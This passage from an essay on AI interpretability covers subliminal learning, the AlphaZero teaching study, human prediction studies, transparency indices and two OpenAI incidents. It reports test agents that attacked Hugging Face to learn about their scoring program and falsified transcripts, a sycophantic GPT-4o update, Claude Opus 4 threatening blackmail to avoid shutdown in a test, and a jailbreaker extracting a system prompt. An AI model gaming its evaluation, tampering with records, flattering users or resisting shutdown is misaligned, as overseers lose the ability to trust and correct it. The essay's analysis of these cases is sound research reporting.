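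Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this. If the student starts with the same parameters as the teacher did, then under certain conditions a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data moves the student at least partly in the direction the teacher moved. In their experiments, preferences did not pass between different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition on small models called Pythia and found that it was too strict. They trained many students on number lists and counted those that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did:

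| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same finished base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, but the effect is usually very small without it. A shared starting point matters even less when students learn from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its chosen numbers. With that method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs that Tang and colleagues tried.

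Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a method of further training that saves computation by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it also depended on the wording around the questions. Student models trained with an opening instruction that called them ChatGPT named wolves in up to 97.9% of their answers under the same instruction, but in about 1% when the instruction called them Qwen. Tang and colleagues did find the effect in a Pythia model after training all its parameters, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. The sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss. It makes the effect less likely to show up by accident in ordinary use, but it also makes a trait easy to miss, because a test with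 the wrong opening instruction would find nothing.

The mechanism is partly understood. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling a teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a particular direction, and that the student learns nearly the same shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it generated its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. They could also predict fairly well which preferences would pass on by adding the direction to an untrained copy of the model and checking whether its answers changed. Adding it had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't acquire those preferences. This explanation seems incomplete for abilities. On letter counting, the best single direction Dubiński and colleagues could find scored 48.8%, while the student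 scored 59.8%.

The number lists also contain some clues. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher used each number, then replaced the numbers in an ordinary model's lists with random ones drawn at the teacher's rates. This kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in another family. A statistician could have spotted the unusual frequencies by comparing the lists with those of an untouched model. But the statistician could not have inferred a connection to wolves from the surplus of certain numbers, because their meaning depended on the parameters of the model about to be trained on them.

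Subliminal learning is therefore an obstacle to explaining a model by reading its data. Someone could read every number list and still not find out why the student preferred wolves. A search for matching words would mislead them by turning up an unrelated page about wolves. The researchers were still sure of the cause, because they had a control student whose data differed only in which model wrote it. To find the cause and partly explain it, they needed the teacher, the student's starting parameters and the ability to run the training again.

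### Models that learn from other models

Those three things are often missing when companies train models on text written by other models. Suppose a teacher model picks up a wrong date from a web page and repeats it in 1,000 differently worded exercises, which are then used to train a student model. Applying a tool like OLMoTrace to the student's training data would lead to the exercises. Tracing the date back to the web page would require the teacher's training data and, if another model wrote some of that, the other model's training data too.

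A teacher's behavior isn't enough to predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on invented documents to prefer bears, and varied where in each document the preference appeared. Teachers trained on documents with the preference at the beginning showed it about as strongly as those trained on documents with it at the end, but they passed on much less of it. Tang and colleagues conclude that people must examine a teacher's training data as well as its behavior to know what it passes on.

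Influences are even harder to trace when the student writes the training text itself and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word, as V4 did from DeepSeek-AI's specialist models. In the version that Tang and colleagues studied, the training text contained no mention of the animal and no words written by the teacher. The student picked up the preference from the teacher's probabilities, partly from those for animal names that never appeared in the text, so searching the text could not have revealed it. When the researchers excluded the names of ten animals from the calculation, in every spelling that takes up a single token, the student still picked up some of the preference, but much less. To make this influence traceable, a developer would have to keep the teacher's parameters and any instructions it received, along with the student's parameters from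 before the training, so that somebody could repeat the process with a different teacher and compare the results.

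## Studies of whether people can learn from and predict the models

An accurate explanation is of little use if nobody can understand it. Specialists used elaborate tools to produce the neuron labels and circuits described so far. Only experiments with people can show whether anyone can learn from a model or predict what it will do.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Fazi's argument for incommensurability depends on the premise that people could not have formed a self-taught network's concepts, but people might still be able to learn them from examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with four of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero, like AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself and saw no human games. It produces no text or pictures, so the study is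 evidence about what people can learn, but not direct evidence about generative models.

Many of AlphaZero's concepts are ones people already have. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

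AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that follows many possible lines of play. The researchers extracted concepts from both parts together:

1. They took a position and recorded the network's activations along the line that AlphaZero preferred and along lines that its search had rejected.
2. They looked for a set of weights, one per neuron, that gave the preferred line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step. The score is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. (For plans that work by avoiding something, the preferred line had to score lower.)
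3. Of all the sets that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs. This sets most of the weights to zero. The result is a "concept vector".

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 in the preferred line and 1 in a rejected line, while a second neuron has an activation of 1 in both. Weights of 1 and 0 give the preferred line a score of 3 and the rejected line a score of 1. The second neuron gets a weight of 0 because its activation doesn't help tell the lines apart.

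The procedure produced many vectors that were useless for teaching because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To filter the vectors, Schut and colleagues used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. It learned much faster from the concept positions than from random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it was learning more than how a stronger player moves. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

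The researchers then checked for novelty. They derived one set of basic activation patterns from grandmasters' games and another from AlphaZero's, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently reproduced its vector more accurately than the grandmasters' did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both filters.

All four players were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, but nobody named or described the concepts to them. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

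| Player | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In a puzzle that tested this concept, one grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance exposed the black king. In one line of play, this made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen (9 points on the usual scale) for a knight and a bishop (6 points together), which ordinary chess teaching warns against. That grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

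### How much the gains prove

The study had no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final round (the researchers assigned puzzles to rounds at random). Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. Giving a second group AlphaZero's solutions to random positions would have tested this, but the researchers made that comparison only for the student program, not for the grandmasters.

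The reported gain also looks more precise than it should. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But players solve whole puzzles, so the changes must be whole numbers that add up to 11, and the usual formula then gives a standard error of at least 0.3. That puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

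The scoring may have hidden some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that players in the final round often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies. This version also describes an apparent failure to learn, in which a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's choice in a later puzzle on the same concept.

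Even with these weaknesses, the study is evidence against the strongest reading of Fazi's argument, because people seem to have learned ideas that a machine had formed without them. It is much weaker evidence of how many machine concepts people could learn, because the filters discarded nearly all the candidates and the method could find only concepts that correspond to a simple weighted sum of activations.

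It is also unclear how well the players understood what they learned. They received no definitions of the concepts, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may be incomplete. A grandmaster who finds the right move in a new position has learned something but may not be able to explain it to a weaker player. In Kuhn's terms, this kind of learning is closer to learning a foreign word from its use than to translating it.

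### What happened to human Go

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs outside the laboratory for about a decade. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move the program would have made. Professionals' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that had never appeared in earlier games, and a larger share of those moves were good.

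A before-and-after comparison can't show that the programs caused the improvement, but other studies make it likely. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which the quality of play changed little until early 2017, when a free engine based on deep learning came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years, with younger players improving most. Another study found that Go players with access to such an engine improved significantly, while players in the South Korean army, who had no access, did not.

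The players may simply have been copying programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human players and a program similar to AlphaGo Zero choose the same move increasingly often, with a steep rise since 2017. The new moves don't rule out copying, because a professional could find a surprising move by consulting a program at home and play it the next day. The move would be new to the record of human games even though the player didn't invent it.

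Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could account for the improvement, but a record of moves can't show why a player chose them. A better test of understanding would be to see how players respond when an opponent makes a weak reply that no program would have suggested. Someone who had only memorised the sequence would often fail to exploit the mistake.

Players have certainly not learned everything the programs can do. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has reached an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game. A player rated 3,900 would be 1,285 points below AlphaGo Zero and should win about one game in 1,600.

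### Whether explanations help people predict a model

The grandmasters were trying to play better, not to predict AlphaZero's behaviour in general. Researchers measure simulatability, the degree to which a person can correctly predict a model's output. In a forward test, the person predicts the output for a new input. In a counterfactual test, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

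Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) was an early test of whether explanations help people predict a network's outputs. The subjects were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples of a network's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases between correct and incorrect network outputs, so students couldn't do well just by working out the true answer.

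The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the network near a particular input by giving a weight to each of a few features, such as a person's education. The second kind shows the "prototype" most similar to the input, which is an example the network has stored as a typical case. The third gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, the fourth shows a series of changes to the input that would reverse the output, and the fifth combines the other four.

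Most of the explanations made no clear difference. On the census records, students were right about 71% of the time without explanations, and LIME raised this by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 9. No method clearly helped with film reviews. Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points. The LIME and prototype gains were the only two significant results out of 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

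Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual tests either. Students rated the combined explanations among the best, although these didn't noticeably improve their predictions. People can evidently find an explanation satisfying without learning from it how the model behaves.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a similar result for a network that answered questions about pictures. Highlighting the parts of a picture that affected the network's answer didn't help people predict that answer. These results show that the explanations available at the time added little to people's ability to predict the networks. The networks were still somewhat predictable, since most students beat chance without any explanation.

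A language model can write its own explanations, which read more naturally than a list of weights. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether these explanations let people correctly predict the model's answers to other questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model then says, correctly, that penguins can't, its explanation was misleading. Chen and colleagues found that explanations often misled readers in this way, and that plausible explanations were no better than implausible ones at helping readers predict the model's answers. This fits the evidence that a model's account of its reasoning often doesn't match its computation.

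*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) mentions a 2025 study that extended counterfactual tests to longer generated answers. In that study, explanations helped more with tasks that depended on skill than with those that depended on knowledge. This would make sense if a skill works roughly the same way from one problem to the next. Knowing why a model got one composer's birthday right is little help in predicting whether it knows another's.

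Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use language models in place of human judges. But a model can bypass the explanation, for instance by working out the answer for itself, and its success would then not measure the quality of the explanation. A language model might also make good use of an explanation that no person could follow, so these tests can't show whether people understand anything.

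### How people guess where a model will fail

Ordinary users rarely see a formal explanation. They try a chatbot on a few questions and decide what else to trust it with. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise in this way. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and literature.

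For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, so the researchers had to search for pairs where they did. When people revised their estimates, they did so in consistent ways. BERT, a fairly small language model, could predict from the text of the questions whether somebody would change their mind, and did so better than larger and newer models.

A more capable model can perform worse in practice because of how people generalise about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable calculus. B therefore gets every question right that A does, and more.

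Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. After watching A fail at calculus, the user gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. After watching B solve a hard calculus problem, the user assumes that it can do the easier kind too, gives it all 300 questions, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. B is the better choice if mistakes do little harm, but A is better if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

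Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes had minor consequences, larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people drew overconfident conclusions from a short interaction. The study combined the models' actual answers with predictions of what people would believe, and did not observe people delegating real work.

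People who overestimate a model in this way assume that if it has a harder skill, it also has the easier ones. Flying examiners make this inference about pilots, but a language model's abilities don't have to build on each other in the same order as a person's.

Participants saw only one answer before revising their estimates, and the researchers didn't tell them which model had given it. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day may learn its weaknesses, at least until the company replaces it. The models in the study are also old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but their mistakes may not be easier to predict, since people who use a model that rarely fails have fewer chances to learn when it does.

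### Confidence in fluent answers

People also have to judge whether a particular answer is right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

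The researchers then had the models express more or less certainty, depending on the probability each model had internally assigned to its answer. Participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely as a result and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Part of the gap between what people believed and what was true came from how the models worded their answers. Revising the wording to reflect the probability a model gave its answer narrowed the gap, and nobody had to explain how the model arrived at that probability. But this method helps only as far as the probability is reliable. If a model gives a high probability to a false answer, the revised wording will sound confident too.

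### What researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. Only about a fifth of those who answered this question thought the odds were better than even.

The question set a demanding standard, defining knowledge of the true reasons as the system correctly explaining its own decision-making in a way people can understand. A researcher could expect specialists to trace many answers successfully by 2028 and still reply that users won't get true reasons from the chatbot. The survey also came before the first attempts to trace circuits in commercial models, so it records what researchers expected and doesn't assess current methods.

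In physics, the concern is about understanding AI's results as well as the models that produce them. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. In it, Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because physics aims to understand things from first principles. He doesn't think it is inevitable. Tools that may themselves use AI could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow.

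Krenn's remedy will work if people can understand the solutions piece by piece, in Zerilli's sense. If a solution depends on thousands of small effects that all interact, breaking it up may produce only a long list of those effects.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the AlphaZero study, wants to teach people what the machines have learned instead of describing the machines only in terms people already know. She borrows an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who called the tasks that learners can manage with help but not alone their "zone of proximal development". This is why the chess study used world champions, who were the people most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas with help. If she is right, what people can understand can change, and may depend on how well they are taught. Her approach also suggests that understanding of some machine concepts would spread slowly,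 starting with a few experts.

According to the excerpt, the method may not carry over to science, which has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle. A puzzle takes minutes, and a program far stronger than any human can mark the answer. A physicist who had learned a network's way of predicting how a material behaves would have to wait for an experiment to check a prediction. Scientists also have to justify their methods to colleagues, so a skill they couldn't put into words would be of limited use.

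In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter argues that AI systems doing research might develop concepts that don't match human ones. He fears that their discoveries could be lost, because people can't use discoveries that nobody can interpret. He cites chess engines as a precedent, since players trust them for being plainly stronger even when their moves make no sense to anyone.

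Carter's own example of the diabetes drug metformin suggests otherwise, since millions of people have taken it without anyone fully understanding how it works, as was once true of aspirin. Carter replies that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. But a drug proposed by a machine could go through the same trials, which are the kind of independent check that Duede has in mind. Carter's worry is more convincing when a machine makes a million proposals, because people can test only a few and need some understanding of the proposals to choose which ones.

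Carter proposes building systems to explain machine-made findings to human researchers. Hase and Bansal's study of students shows that if developers judged such a system by how much scientists liked its explanations, they might end up with one that people enjoyed reading but learned little from. A better test would be whether scientists can use an explanation to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet.

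## What observation of deployed systems and company disclosures shows

Researchers running an experiment can choose a behaviour their tools can explain, but a company whose model starts behaving strangely has to explain whatever happened, usually within days or weeks. OpenAI has had to do this at least twice, once with a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and once with a group of test agents that attacked another company.

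### Why GPT-4o became a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message), and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

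OpenAI published a longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

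Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If one change reduces the main signal's share of the total to 80%, with users' ratings making up the rest, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If a second change takes off another 20 percentage points, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. Testing either change alone would not have revealed the problem, because the honest reply would still have scored higher.

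OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have contributed. It had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory generally did so. A company could measure how much each of three changes contributed by training the model with every combination of them, which would take eight runs, including one with none of the changes. That would be expensive, but nobody would need to understand the model's parameters.

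The review explains the behaviour without referring to the model's neurons. Knowing which rewards had changed was enough to suggest a remedy, but not to explain why the model praised one user's bad idea and not another's.

OpenAI's failure to predict the problem also had little to do with inscrutability. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve updates measured it. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's managers relied on the favourable results instead. They later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for flattery before future releases.

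People outside the company knew much less. OpenAI hadn't announced the update prominently, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information about the changes. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into outputting its system prompt, which he then compared with the one in use after the rollback. He took the differences as clues to what had caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so some of the differences may have come from that fix.

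Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the flattery contradicted the company's published specification of how its models should behave, which has a section on the subject. Outsiders could judge this without access to the model because the specification was public. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had found the company's first statement "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure. The second statement removed much of the opacity for outsiders by disclosing what OpenAI's staff already knew.

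### How METR inferred the agents' motives

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by operating software) on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

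METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They had two main sets of records:

- more than 70,000 messages and files from the board;
- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its complete chain of thought, with most of them very long and many running to millions of tokens.

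To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the records captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, but every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. To study motives, they had it label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as showing interest in the program that would score their exercises, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Because an agent could have several labels, at least 86 had both of the most common ones, so the labels can't show which of those two motives mattered more. When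 asked to choose one main motive for each agent, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the scoring program for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30.

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a search for information about the scoring program, but warned that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart and that nobody had had time to check the labels in detail. Such counts can also depend heavily on the criteria. In a separate search for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts, a strict standard gave at least 20% and a looser one about 50%.

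The chains of thought are better evidence here than in the experiments with hints, because the agents could hardly have planned for several days without writing much of the plan down. The agents also showed no sign of trying to disguise their chains of thought, even while they were researching ways to falsify the rest of the record. METR found strong evidence that agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. Such text is weaker evidence of why they went ahead, since a model's stated reasons aren't always the real ones.

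METR's investigators had less confidence in their account than in accounts of simpler incidents, largely because they relied on AI to read the records. GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary didn't make clear that an agent's action was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies, but they weren't confident that they would have, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

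### What METR could not determine

Researchers can test a motive by changing the circumstances. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring program worked, agents that already had its code should be less inclined to join the attack. METR couldn't run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI says it also restricted its own researchers' access.

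Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate. This could explain why so many followed requests from the board, but METR had no mandate to look into it. The Decoder reports that METR had proposed a fuller kind of investigation, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and might take weeks or months.

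A few gaps do look technical. The investigators were unsure why the agents seemed to assume that the scoring program would examine their actions but not their reasoning. They suggested that the agents might have learned this in training, because OpenAI tries not to base rewards on chains of thought, or from a paper about the exercises. Someone with the model and its training records could test both ideas, but a definite answer might require tracing circuits through a very long run, which no published method can do reliably.

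The private version of METR's report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how the main model had been trained and used. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, but the public can't check this.

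### What companies disclose

Both incidents involved OpenAI, which disclosed more about them than it had to. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, covers more companies. It scores them on 100 indicators, each of which sets out what a company would have to make public. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the team searched for public information, partly with AI agents, and reviewed by hand everything the agents found. Companies could respond and clarify their practices before the scores were final.

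Companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, so most of that improvement had disappeared.

The drop may overstate the growth in secrecy, because the index also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the team added indicators, made several harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. The new companies can't account for the whole decline, because six that had been scored before also lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral). Some of those six may have disclosed as much as before and scored lower because the criteria were stricter. But companies also stopped disclosing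 some information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported in 2024 how much computation and energy it had used for training, but did not in 2025.

Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Twenty of the 100 indicators deal with it, including the five largest sources of each kind of data, the mix of languages, and whether outsiders can obtain or reproduce the data. Even DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged only 30 for overall transparency.

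Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models, which limits what people can learn from the results. If a model solves 90 of 100 problems but 60 of the 100 were in its training data, it may have solved as few as 30 that it had never seen. Outsiders can't calculate this without knowing the overlap, no matter how well they can interpret the model's neurons.

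IBM's score suggests that most companies are more secretive than the technology requires. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may insist on knowing more. Consumer companies could still have commercial or legal reasons to stay silent, such as copyright lawsuits. Wan and colleagues add that a company's score depends a good deal on how much effort it puts into reporting. The score also doesn't measure how well anyone understands the model, so IBM could satisfy 95 indicators without being able to explain any of its model's answers.

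### What the European Union requires

European law now obliges companies to reveal something about their training data. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. According to the template that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a summary has to include:

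- the approximate amount of text, images and other data, in broad bands;
- the names of large public datasets;
- the websites that supplied the most data, namely the top 10% of all the domains collected, ranked by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer);
- whether the company used licensed material, its users' data or synthetic data, with some details of each;
- what the company did to respect copyright and remove illegal content.

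The bands are broad. The highest for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so a company would give the same answer for V4-Pro's 33 trillion as for a model trained on 11 trillion. Companies don't have to list individual works, name their smaller web sources or release any of the data. A novelist could learn from a summary that a company had copied a lot from a certain website, but not whether it had copied her novel.

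A summary like this helps someone looking for a major source or a neglected language. It is far too coarse for tracing an output with a tool like OLMoTrace, and even less useful for detecting subliminal learning. Lawmakers mainly wanted to help copyright holders enforce their rights, but they also wanted to protect trade secrets. The law does not require companies to disclose most of the missing information about their data.

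### Whether "black box" is an excuse

Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, accuses the AI industry of benefiting from the confusion between what nobody knows and what companies won't reveal. The essay appeared in Tech Policy Press, where the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio was a fellow. In his view, "black box" properly refers to the difficulty of following a network's calculations, but companies let it suggest that their products have mysterious minds. This makes the products seem more impressive and draws attention away from choices that people made, such as which training data to use, what to write in the system prompt, and how to alter what users type before the model receives it. Companies could disclose any of these now, and Salvaggio calls withholding them a policy decision.

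Salvaggio's main example is a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 fictional emails. The emails showed that an engineer planned to shut the model down and implied that he was having an affair. In 84% of the runs, the model produced text threatening to blackmail him. Press reports treated this as a sign of something hidden, but Salvaggio points out that Anthropic's researchers had left the model only two options, blackmail or shutdown. He thinks the behaviour is easy to explain, because a model given a dramatic story continues it.

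Salvaggio's account is a fair criticism of the press reports, but it doesn't explain much. If the model had accepted shutdown in 84% of the runs, one could equally have said that it was continuing the story, since there are also stories about noble machines. Like Hill's "white box", the account covers the general principle but can't predict whether the model would accept shutdown, or what a small change to the emails would do. Salvaggio also claims that what appears most often in the data appears most often in the output, but that rule can't explain how a student model learns from lists of numbers to prefer wolves.

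His charge is stronger against organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, gives the example of nH Predict, an algorithm used by the American health insurer UnitedHealth. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about how the algorithm worked. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to hand over policies, training materials, employees' performance records and information about its internal AI review board. People can read these documents without understanding neural networks. Like Burrell, the article distinguishes three kinds of opacity and treats only one as technical.

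The obvious reply to Salvaggio is that developers with access to everything also say they don't understand their models. In a passage that Salvaggio quotes from the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand how their own creations work. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

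Amodei can read Anthropic's system prompts and training data, so secrecy can't be the reason he doesn't understand Claude. His word alone is weak evidence, because his company sells the product he describes as mysterious and also researches ways to make it less so. But Anthropic's work on circuit tracing supports him, since it gave satisfying insight into only a minority of prompts even though the researchers had access to every parameter. Calling this lack of understanding "unprecedented" seems too strong, because people long used steam engines and aspirin without a theory of either, though neither had nearly as many uses as a language model.

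Salvaggio accepts that Amodei spoke accurately about the inner workings of networks, so the two disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Companies can be ignorant of how their models compute an output and still use that ignorance to avoid questions they could easily answer. OpenAI's staff knew they had added a reward for pleasing users, even if they did not know how GPT-4o produced a particular compliment.

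### Horvitz and West's warning

In "A narrowing window to understand AI", a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argue that the technical part of the problem will get worse. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that they don't expect people to understand every parameter. They want people to keep enough insight to oversee the systems and catch risks early, and they identify two ways people could lose it.

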